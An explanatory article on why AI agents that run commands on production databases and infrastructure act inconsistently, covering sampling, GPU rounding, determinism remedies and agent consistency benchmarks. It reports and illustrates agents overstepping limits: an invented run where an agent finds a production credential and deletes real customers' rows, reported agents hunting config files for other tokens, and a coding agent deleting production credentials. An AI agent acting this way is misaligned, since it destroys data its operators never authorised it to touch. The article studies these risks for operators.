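# Non-determinism and model drift in AI agents that change production databases and configurations

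## How an AI agent comes to change a database or a configuration

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task or something stops it. Companies now let agents run commands on live databases, cloud accounts and configuration files, work that engineers used to do by hand or with scripts. Unlike a script, an agent may run different commands each time it does the same task. *Non-determinism* means that repeated runs with the same input and the same stated configuration give different results. *Drift* means a lasting change over time in how a deployed system tends to behave. Variation in a chatbot's wording does little harm, but an agent's output can be a command that the database executes.

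Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines an agent in *Building effective agents* as a system in which a language model directs its own steps and its own use of tools. A program that uses a language model but follows a path fixed in advance by ordinary code is a workflow. People use agents so that nobody has to foresee each step, but this also means that nobody can list beforehand the commands an agent will send.

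### Databases, credentials and configuration kept as code

A company that runs an online service usually keeps at least two copies of it. Production is the live system that users depend on, and staging is the copy where engineers try changes first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* rates harm on a scale of 0 to 10, with deleting rows from a production database at 7 and overwriting a scratch file on one's own machine at 0.

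The two copies often run the same software and hold tables with the same names. Sometimes only an address and a credential separate them. A credential is a key, password or token that lets its holder act on a system within the permissions it carries. The database checks the credential but not why the holder has it.

Most business databases use a language called SQL for commands. `SELECT` reads rows, `INSERT` adds them, `UPDATE` changes them and `DELETE` removes them. A `DELETE` command normally includes a `WHERE` clause, a condition that selects the rows to remove. Without that clause, the command removes every row and leaves an empty table. According to *DELETE*, a manual page for the widely used database PostgreSQL, the command normally returns only the number of rows it removed, and a count of zero is not an error. A command that removes every row by mistake therefore returns much the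 same reply as a correct deletion.

`DROP TABLE` removes the table itself, along with its indexes, constraints (rules about what the rows may contain) and triggers (small programs that run whenever a row changes). Anyone with the `DELETE` privilege on a table can empty it, but only the table's owner, the schema's owner or a superuser can drop it, according to PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE*.

Engineers change the structure of a database, for example by adding a column, with short scripts called schema migrations. A migration tool runs these scripts in order so that staging and production go through the same steps. Some of these tools have also had a reset command, which wipes the database and rebuilds it from scratch. This is useful on a developer's laptop but catastrophic on a live system. The AI Incident Database lists a 2026 report of an agent that wiped a live database with a normal-looking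 migration command. Prisma removed the reset command from version 8 of its migration tool, as it announced in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*.

Servers, networks and the databases themselves also have a configuration, and many teams keep it as code: text files that describe what ought to exist. Terraform, from the company HashiCorp, is a common tool for turning such files into real infrastructure. Its first command, `terraform plan`, does three things, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. It reads the current state of the objects that already exist, compares them with the configuration, and proposes the actions that would make the two match. It changes nothing. The second command carries the proposal out, and HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes two ways of running it:

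- Without a saved plan, `terraform apply` computes a new one and waits for someone to approve it. The option `-auto-approve` skips the wait.
- With a saved plan file, it asks nothing, because Terraform treats the act of passing the file as the approval. It then makes only the changes in that file.

A natural time for a person to review the changes is between `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`, but this offers no protection if the agent adds `-auto-approve` or saves a plan and immediately applies it. The preview can also go out of date if someone else changes the system in the meantime, so HashiCorp tells teams to check the final plan again before they apply it. Terraform also has a destroy mode, which is meant to remove everything Terraform manages, and that can include databases and their backups. In February 2026, a deletion involving Claude Code and Terraform reportedly removed both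 from the course platform DataTalks.Club, according to the AI Incident Database.

### From the request to an executed command

The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Other software has to do the acting, and engineers call the software around the model the harness: the system prompt, settings, memory and tools, and the loop that runs them. The steps in Anthropic's *How tool use works* are much the same in most agents:

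1. The harness sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request with a name and arguments. A call might name the tool `run_sql` and give the text of a SQL statement as its argument.
3. The harness runs the tool, using whatever credential it has for that system.
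4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

The model receives a tool's description and output, but never its code. If `run_sql` connects to production and the description omits this, the conversation may contain no sign of it.

The user's request is a small part of what the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the rest for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt starts with a system message, followed by tool definitions and instructions specific to the model. Next come a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and network addresses the agent may reach), rules on when to ask for permission, instructions that the harness gathers from several of the user's files, and the current directory. The request comes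 last. OpenAI's server controls the content of the system message, so part of the prompt can change even if an operator freezes all their own files.

The context also changes during a task. Each tool result lengthens it, and when it passes a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version that represents the conversation so far. The list of tools can change during a task too, because outside servers may supply some of them and can alter what they offer. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for shell commands. Tools from outside servers, which quite likely include the database connection, have to enforce their own limits.

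Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the loop as a chain:

S(r) → Y(r) → A(r) → O(r) → S(r+1)

Here S(r) is the state at round r, which consists of the user's goal, the conversation, any retrieved material, the available tools and the environment (including files and database contents). Y(r) is the text that the model generates, and A(r) is the action that the harness extracts from that text. O(r) is the result, which depends on both the action and the environment at that time. A forgotten password in a file that the agent can read is therefore part of the state from the first round, even if nobody meant the agent to have it.

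Chance enters most directly in the step from S(r) to Y(r). A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score z(i) for every possible next token i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), where T is a setting called temperature. The software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more likely it is to draw the top-scoring token. In a toy example from Hydari and Iqbal, where a customer-service agent has four candidate actions, the best-scoring action has a probability of 87% at temperature 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2.

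Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small difference can grow. Hydari and Iqbal give the case of a query that ends in `WHERE status = 'active'` in one run and `WHERE status IN ('active', 'pending')` in another. As prose the two are nearly the same. As commands they pick out different rows. (A temperature of zero makes the software take the top token each time, though answers can still vary, partly for numerical reasons.)

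All this makes it hard to say where "the agent" ends. In *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) count the whole working system as the agent, including its programs, configuration and tool interfaces. That seems right here, because either a new model or a reworded tool description can change what the agent does to a database.

### Three runs of one task

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A company's staging database has a table called `customers`. Testers loaded the same file of 400 customers into it twice, and the second load created 400 duplicate rows, with the keys 90001 to 90400. An engineer asks an agent to remove the duplicate customer rows from the staging database. The system prompt includes the line "Do not change production data." The agent's credential is for staging only, and it owns the table. In every run,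 the agent finds the duplicates, and then the staging server rejects one login. A second try would succeed.

In the first run the agent tries again, gets in and deletes by key:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id BETWEEN 90001 AND 90400;`

The database replies that it has deleted 400 rows. The task is done.

In the second run the agent also tries again, but then it copies the good rows to a file, drops the table, recreates it and reloads the rows. This leaves the same customers as the first run. But the old table had a trigger that wrote every change to an audit log. The new table has no such trigger, so changes are no longer logged, and it may be weeks before anyone notices.

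In the third run, instead of retrying, the agent searches the configuration files for another way in. It finds a production credential and uses it to send the same `DELETE` statement. In the production database, keys 90001 to 90400 now belong to new customers, so the statement deletes their rows. The database again reports 400 rows deleted.

The search in the third run resembles reported incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) reported a deletion that began with a token in an unrelated file.

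People often confuse four questions about an action like this: whether the user asked for it, whether the instructions forbade it, whether the credential permitted it, and what the action did.

| Run | Asked for | Forbidden | Permitted | Done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete by key | Yes | No | Yes | 400 duplicates gone from staging |
| Drop and reload | The result, yes; the method, left open | No | Yes, as owner of the table | The same, and the audit trigger gone |
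| Production credential | No | Yes | Yes, by the credential it found | 400 real customers gone from production |

The agent had permission for what it did in all three runs, as the "permitted" column shows. If the staging credential had allowed only reading and deleting rows, the second run would have failed at the drop. The first run would still have gone through, and so would the third, which used a different credential. The SQL statement does not distinguish good runs from bad ones either, since the first and third runs sent the same statement.

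The second run is hard to classify because nobody forbade it, and whether the engineer's request covered it is a matter of opinion. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an operation as overeager if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive. By this definition the third run was overeager, and even its search for passwords could count if the files were on the list. The second run remains unclear, because people can still disagree about whether the prompt implicitly authorised it.

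In one test case from Qu and colleagues, a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to tidy up a folder. It completes the task but deletes every file in the folder, including the only copy of a set of production credentials. Qu and colleagues also ran paired scenarios with and without a passage that spelled out what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% without it. They consider including such a passage a flaw in test design, since an agent that can check its actions against a written list no longer has to infer the limits. An operator could reasonably conclude from the same results that it helps to write the limits down.

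*SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark of the same behaviour, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios are designed to elicit it, so that figure is not an estimate of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

An agent can overstep for different reasons even when the action is the same. Anthropic distinguishes overeagerness, where an agent understands the goal and goes beyond what the user would approve, from an honest mistake about what an action will affect. Either could explain the loss of the 400 customer records in the third run. If the file labelled the credential "production", the agent was overeager. If the file labelled it only "database", the agent may have taken it for another staging login.

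Suppose the engineer repeats the task 100 times in March, restoring staging to the same starting point each time. The agent deletes by key in 90 runs, drops and reloads in 9, and uses the production credential in 1 (these numbers are also invented). This variation between runs is non-determinism. If another 100 runs in April give about the same mix, the agent is still non-deterministic but has not drifted. Suppose that in June, with the same request and settings, the counts are 60, 37 and 3. The rise from 1 to 3 could easily be luck, but the fall from 90 to 60 is too large to be luck and counts as drift if it lasts.

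Non-determinism and drift can each occur without the other. An agent that always deleted by key in March and always dropped the table in June would have drifted with no randomness. Consistency does not make an agent safe, since a consistent agent could use the production credential every time. Drift is harder to notice than non-determinism. With the invented counts above, an engineer who tried the task once in March and once in June would probably see the agent delete by key both times.

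## Why the same model can give different answers to the same request

Some of the variation between an agent's runs is deliberate. At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random, partly because text made only of top-scoring tokens tends to get repetitive. The rest of the variation is a side effect of how shared servers do arithmetic, and it remains at temperature zero.

### Sampling

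The software chooses each token by generating a random number between 0 and 1 and looking up which token that number corresponds to. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The software lays them end to end between 0 and 1, so the third token covers the stretch from 0.30 to 0.60. If the number is 0.45, the software writes the third token. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the number comes from a pseudo-random generator, an ordinary program whose whole sequence is determined by a starting value called the seed. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software writes the same tokens.

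An operator can make sampling repeatable by fixing the seed, or avoid random sampling by setting the temperature to zero. Both methods work only if the model computes the same probabilities every time, and on a shared server it often doesn't.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004 rounds to 1000 at each step, so the total is 1000. If it adds in pairs, the first pair rounds to 1000, the second makes 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010. The exact sum is 1012. Neither order is a bug, but rounding gives them different totals. BF16, a common number format for running language models, keeps between two and three digits, so this example is close to practice.

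A language model computes its scores from many such sums, usually on GPUs, which are chips with many small processors that work in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a GPU routine (a *kernel*) can change the order of addition. If the routine has a single row of four numbers to add, it gives half the row to each of two processors and then combines the halves, as (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four rows, there is enough work to give each processor whole rows, and each processor adds its rows from left to right. These are the two orders in the example above.

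The number of rows depends on how many requests the server is processing together. To save money, a server runs many users' requests through the model as a batch, and requests join and leave the batch between tokens. The same request may therefore get different rounding at a busy moment than at a quiet one. Other users' requests affect the rounding only by changing the size of the batch, so their text does not leak into the answer.

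In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes the different answers to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch. The server returns exactly the same answers when given exactly the same batch, but a user controls only one request in it, so the result looks random to the user. An older explanation held that a GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order and that their results are added in order of arrival. The company tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was bit-for-bit identical. Some kernels do add results in order of arrival, but running a language model normally uses none of them.

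A rounding difference usually doesn't change the output, because the most likely token is well ahead of the next one, but it can when the two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where the model's next word was either "know" or "have". In one run, "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so at temperature zero the two runs wrote different words. When tokens are sampled at random, fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because a slight change in the probabilities can make the same random draw select a different token if it falls near the border between two.

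Once two runs choose different tokens, they have different inputs for every token that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small Llama model one at a time, then again at six per second so that the server batched them. Typically the first few hundred tokens of an answer matched, but after the first mismatch most answers hardly matched. This comparison is harsh, because one extra word shifts everything after it out of position. For an agent, the two nearly tied options might be retrying a rejected login and searching the configuration files.

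### Measurements at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model that anyone can download, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 responses were identical.

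That is good evidence for the cause, since nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence of harm, because two texts count as distinct whether they differ by a comma or by a fact. At the first split, both versions were true, since Queens is part of New York City.

Yuan and colleagues measured how correctness varied when they ran four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems. They used twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The largest variation was in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers) on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Across the configurations, the standard deviation was 9.15 percentage points for its accuracy and about 9,200 tokens for the length of its answers. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary model of the same size, had a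 standard deviation in accuracy of 1.71 points on the same test. Long chains of reasoning contain more near-ties between possible next tokens, and an early difference has more text to affect. However, the test has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model varied by about 1 point.

With BF16 precision, more than 90% of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% with FP32, which uses twice as many bits. Probabilities also tended to be less stable with four GPUs than with two, and with small batches than with large ones.

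Yuan and colleagues still attribute the differing answers to the timing of parallel threads. The passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of this older explanation also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper. Their measurements fit the newer explanation equally well, because they deliberately changed the batch size and the hardware.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five hosted models, including GPT-4o, on eight multiple-choice tasks in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran every task ten times with the temperature at zero and the seed fixed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs. On college mathematics, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question.

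This study also reports a larger gap, of up to 70%, between two scores calculated across all ten runs. The higher score counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the lower score counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. Other papers often cite this gap, and Zhao and colleagues describe it as the gap between the best and worst observed outcomes, but no run scored that high or that low.

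Atil and colleagues could only guess why the answers varied, because they had no access to the servers. But when they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, it gave the same answers every time.

### What commercial services offer in late 2026

Those hosted models are now old, and newer ones give the customer less control. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, using 70 prompts. Each prompt asked whether a set of documents showed that a medical device met a requirement, and the model had to answer *Satisfied*, *Not satisfied* or *Cannot determine*. Suzuki used every model through both the developer's own service and a cloud platform, and sent each prompt five times a day. The table shows how many of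 the 70 prompts had something change between the five runs of the first day. The first number in each pair is for the developer's own service.

| Model | Request for temperature zero | Verdict changed | Any text changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rejected | 6 and 10 | 70 and 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rejected | 14 and 18 | 70 and 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected | 11 and 10 | 70 and 70 |
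| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | 13 and 14 | 70 and 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | 4 and 0 | 31 and 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Accepted but ignored | 0 and 1 | 52 and 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accepted but ignored | 0 and 0 | 14 and 11 |

Customers cannot switch off the deliberate randomness in four of the seven models. The Gemini models also ignore the setting, yet their verdicts hardly changed within a day. Suzuki could observe the services only from outside, so he could not tell how much of the variation came from sampling and how much from rounding.

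Setting a seed gives little guarantee of repeatable output. Suzuki notes that providers describe seeds as "best effort", and *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) reports the same of the Gemini service and of Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models. It can also be hard to tell whether a setting has any effect. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a request to GPT-5.5 with a temperature of 1.5, which that model does not support. The gateway between the customer and OpenAI accepted the request without an error. An operator who sets the temperature to zero through such a gateway could easily believe that the setting took effect even if it did not.

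Suzuki's employer sells a deterministic system for this kind of assessment, which is a reason for some caution, but the most useful experiment is simple enough to repeat. Suzuki served one open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, to eight simultaneous senders. With a fixed order of addition, all 350 answers matched those the model gave when it handled requests one at a time. When the order was not fixed, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on 5.

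### The remedies and their cost in speed

The most direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. It has to be slower, because no single order is fastest for both one row and four. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, now has a mode that uses such kernels. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode is still in beta, and operators turn it on with one environment variable. It runs on fairly recent NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel, and its developers have tested it on models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, among others. It also works above temperature zero if each request includes a seed.

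Other methods keep the faster kernels. LLM-42, built by Gond and colleagues, lets the server generate tokens as usual and checks them afterwards. At short intervals, it reruns the model on the latest stretch of text in a fixed-size batch. If the tokens match, it releases them. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. The check adds little overhead because the model can process a stretch of existing text all at once. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

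LLM-42 also checks only the requests marked for deterministic output. In the deterministic mode of SGLang, another serving program, one such request among eleven slowed all eleven, and the server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. With LLM-42, it was 911.

CoRun processes each prompt separately, then generates answers in a batch of fixed size (256 places in the experiments), filling any empty places with dummy entries. This suits a busy server, but with a single active request and more than 64 places to fill, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels.

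Two papers from November 2026 report much lower overhead. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch shape fixed. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values the server uses to choose among its kernels. It also reports that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Method | Who measured it | Cost compared with normal serving |
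| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch-invariant kernels, early version | Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds for 1,000 short answers, up from 26 |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Zhao and colleagues | Up to 74% less output per second |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Suzuki | 18% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Gond and colleagues | 24% to 36% less output per second |
| CoRun | Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds for one decoding step, up from 19.4 (vLLM's mode: 88.4) |
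| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | 4% to 17% more time per token |

The models, chips and loads differ too much for a ranking, as the two rows for vLLM's mode show. Most of the low figures also come from the people who built the methods. Still, the overhead has fallen a lot since 2025, and even the higher figures might be acceptable for an agent that sends a few hundred requests a day to a production database.

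All of these guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. CoRun's, for example, requires the same model files, sampling settings, chips and software, and the same split of the model across GPUs. When Suzuki moved the whole pipeline to another type of GPU, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. Changing one of vLLM's scheduling settings altered 6, even in batch-invariant mode. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system meant to give identical results on different types of chip. Yuan and colleagues suggest higher precision, which makes divergence rare but not impossible and roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged.

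None of this is available to a customer who can't choose how the provider runs its servers. For now, operators who need identical answers have to run an open-weight model themselves.

### Three cases that exact repetition does not cover

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example now runs the agent at temperature zero on a batch-invariant server. The task is still to remove the 400 duplicate customers from staging.

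First, an agent that always picks the top-scoring token may repeat a mistake. Instead of the hypothetical mix of 90 good deletions, 9 rebuilt tables and 1 use of the production credential, 100 runs from exactly the same starting point all do the same thing. That may be the wrong thing, because the top-scoring tokens don't necessarily lead to the careful course of action. The engineer has exchanged a 1% risk for one that is either 0% or 100%, and doesn't know which until the agent has run. The advantage is that a single rehearsal would reveal which, provided it faithfully reproduced the starting point.

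Next, the engineer changes one word and writes "delete" instead of "remove". Xin and colleagues write the guarantee as an equation, here slightly shortened:

F(x, s; B) = F(x, s; B′)

Here x is the prompt, s is the seed, and B and B′ are any two states of the server. Because x is the same on both sides, the equation does not cover prompts that differ even slightly. If "try again" and "look for another credential" are almost equally likely, changing one word of the prompt can change which one the model chooses.

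In practice, the prompt changes even if nobody edits it, because the tool results in it may include timestamps and process IDs. If the staging server includes the time in its login error, the model gets a different prompt on every run.

In the last case, the prompt is the same but the database has changed. If the agent reads the table before it deletes anything, the new contents enter the conversation and change the input from then on. If it doesn't, it sends the same `DELETE` statement as last time. If keys 90001 to 90400 belong to real customers by then, the statement deletes them. The outcome is different even though the model's output is the same, but this is not non-determinism, because the database is part of the agent's input in the wider sense. Hydari and Iqbal say that a second run against a live database is a different experiment unless someone freezes the data or replays recorded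 results.

### What exact repetition is good for

Determinism is most useful for finding out why an agent did something. A complete log shows which commands the agent sent, whether or not the model is deterministic, but it cannot show whether a clearer tool description would have prevented one of them. To test that, an engineer has to rerun the agent with the same recorded inputs, confirm that it does the same thing, and then change only the description. This works only if the original server was also running in a repeatable mode and someone kept the seed, the settings and every tool result. Otherwise, the engineer has to compare how often the agent sends the command under each description. If it does so in 1 of every 100 runs, the engineer needs about 300 runs per description to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

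Repeatability also reduces the number of test runs needed. Suzuki calculates that five identical results in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a different result on each run is no higher than 45%. On a repeatable system, one run is enough for that exact input, but an engineer who wants to know how an agent handles slightly different requests still has to try many of them. Most of the evidence on how often agents vary their actions in practice comes from ordinary, non-repeatable services.

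Repeating an answer does not make it correct or authorised. Suzuki did not measure whether any of the verdicts were correct, and says that a wrong assessment is still wrong when a system reproduces it exactly. Likewise, an agent does not gain authorisation to use the production credential by using it on every run.

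## How often an agent takes different actions on the same task

*Behavioural consistency* is how similar an agent's tool calls are across repeated runs of the same task. Operators have to measure it separately from the wording of the agent's output, because two runs can be worded differently and still send the same commands to a database, or end with the same positive summary even though one of them deleted the wrong rows.

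### Tools, arguments and text

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares runs at three levels: the sequence of tools the agent calls, the arguments it gives them, and the text of its final answer. The paper uses a formula for each of the first two levels and, for the text, counts how often two answers match exactly.

*Tool-sequence similarity* uses the edit distance between two runs, which is the smallest number of tool names that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other:

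similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer sequence)

*Argument consistency* compares the runs one step at a time. Each call has a set of entries, and an entry is an argument's name together with its value. At every step that both runs reach:

consistency = entries that the two calls share ÷ distinct entries in the two calls together

A task's score is the average over all pairs of runs (and, for arguments, over all the steps compared). Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

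Suppose the agent in the duplicate-rows example has two tools. `run_sql` takes the name of a database and a statement, and `read_file` takes a path. Here are the tool calls of two runs:

| Step | Run that tries the login again | Run that uses the production credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | `run_sql`: staging, find duplicates | `run_sql`: staging, find duplicates |
| 2 | `run_sql`: staging, delete (login rejected) | `run_sql`: staging, delete (login rejected) |
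| 3 | `run_sql`: staging, delete | `read_file`: a configuration file |
| 4 | | `run_sql`: production, delete |

Inserting one `read_file` turns the shorter sequence into the longer one, so the edit distance is 1 and the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The arguments match completely at steps 1 and 2 and not at all at step 3, so argument consistency is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67. The call that deletes 400 real customers doesn't affect the argument score, because the other run has no fourth step to compare it with. Yagubyan lists this way of aligning steps as a weakness of the measure.

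### Yagubyan's experiment

Yagubyan ran each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks and collected 1,140 traces, each a record of one run's tool calls. Some tasks involved looking up a contact and sending a message, finding a free hour in a calendar, or adding up the value of some stock. Four were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The ten tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models. The temperature was 1.0, the default at most providers.

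On average, tool-sequence similarity was 0.87 and argument consistency was 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final answers matched word for word.

| Model | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different tool sequences in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
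| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

All six models are old by late 2026, so the numbers are weak evidence of how current models behave. The general pattern, that agents mostly choose the same tools but give them different arguments, seems more likely to last.

Vague requests lowered both scores, from 0.89 on the other tasks to 0.79 for tools, and from 0.72 to 0.52 for arguments. Yagubyan concludes that operators should clarify their requests before they switch models. That is probably good advice, but it rests on a comparison of two different measures of effect size. On a common scale, vagueness and the choice of model each account for roughly 8% of the variation in arguments. For tool sequences, the model accounts for about 15% and vagueness for about 5%.

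Yagubyan also found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and proposed a low-overhead monitor that compares the first two calls of each production run with those of a reference run. But even the hard tasks averaged only about three calls, so the first two steps were most of the run. The monitor would also miss the run that used the production credential in the example above, because that run began with the same two calls as the good run.

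To see whether consistency was related to correctness, Yagubyan scored a run as correct if the agent called the necessary tools, the main arguments matched expected patterns and the final answer covered the request. By this standard, 77.1% of runs were correct. Model-task combinations with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the others.

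Part of this gap follows from the scoring. A run that skips a necessary tool counts as incorrect, and it also lowers the similarity score unless every other run skips the same tool. Difficulty may explain more of the gap, since a hard task can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which longer runs seemed to go with failure, but the relationship largely reversed once researchers controlled for difficulty. Consistent tool use is a reasonable sign that an agent can handle a task, but it is much weaker evidence that a run that differs from the others is wrong.

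### Whether varying arguments do harm

Argument consistency had almost no correlation with correctness in Yagubyan's data (0.12, which could easily be chance), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign. That seems right for these tasks, where much of the variation was in how the agent worded a message, or whether it typed "Alice" or "alice" into a search that ignores capitals. But only three of the ten tools change anything, by sending an email, creating a calendar event or creating a note, and none of them deletes or overwrites data. An agent can repeat a badly worded search, but one wrong digit in a `DELETE` statement can remove somebody else's rows.

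The formula gives both kinds of variation the same score. A second run might make the same three calls as the staging deletion above, except that the last one runs on production. The tool sequences are identical, so their similarity is 1. The last calls share the statement but not the database, which is one shared entry out of three, so argument consistency is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3 = 0.78. If the last call instead stays on staging and only its condition is written differently, as `id >= 90001 AND id <= 90400`, the last calls share the database but not the statement, and argument consistency is again 0.78.

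Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents on tasks where wrong arguments count. Their benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes, insurance claims and requests for access to internal software. After each run, a program compares the database's final contents with the correct contents. Among 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, including some weak ones, 77.6% left a wrong value in some field and 43.3% left a change the task did not call for. A single run could do both. A comparison of tool names would often miss these errors.

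Failed runs also tended to look successful. In 67.2% of them, the agent changed some data, got no explicit error from its last tool call and ended the conversation normally.

### Level scores and flipping outcomes

Most published scores for agents come from one run per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how reliable such scores are by running 500 software bug-fixing tasks ten times in each of 12 configurations, for 60,000 runs in all. The configurations combined three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At the typical level of noise, detecting a true improvement of 2 points would take about nine full benchmark runs per agent, and detecting 1 point would take 36.

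Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread, for the numerical reasons in the previous section. It only delayed the point at which two runs first differed. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first different token moved from the 5th to the 56th. The model also solved fewer tasks in one harness, 20.4% instead of 31.4%.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. The model then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. A small change in wording led to a different action here, but Bjarnason and colleagues do not report how often such an early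 difference changes the outcome.

Fewer studies repeat runs on a database. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Khurana (2026) asked a data-processing agent the same 100 questions three times with each of three models, setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed where the service allowed it.

| Model | Correct answers in each run | Standard deviation, in points | Questions whose outcome changed |
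| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 56, 51, 50 | 3.2 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 60, 60, 64 | 2.3 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68, 70, 70 | 1.2 | 7 |

DeepSeek scored exactly 60 in each of its first two runs. The questions fall into eight categories, such as counting, ranking and finding an average, and the number of correct answers changed in seven of them between those two runs. The gains and losses cancelled out, so an operator who looked only at the total would see no change.

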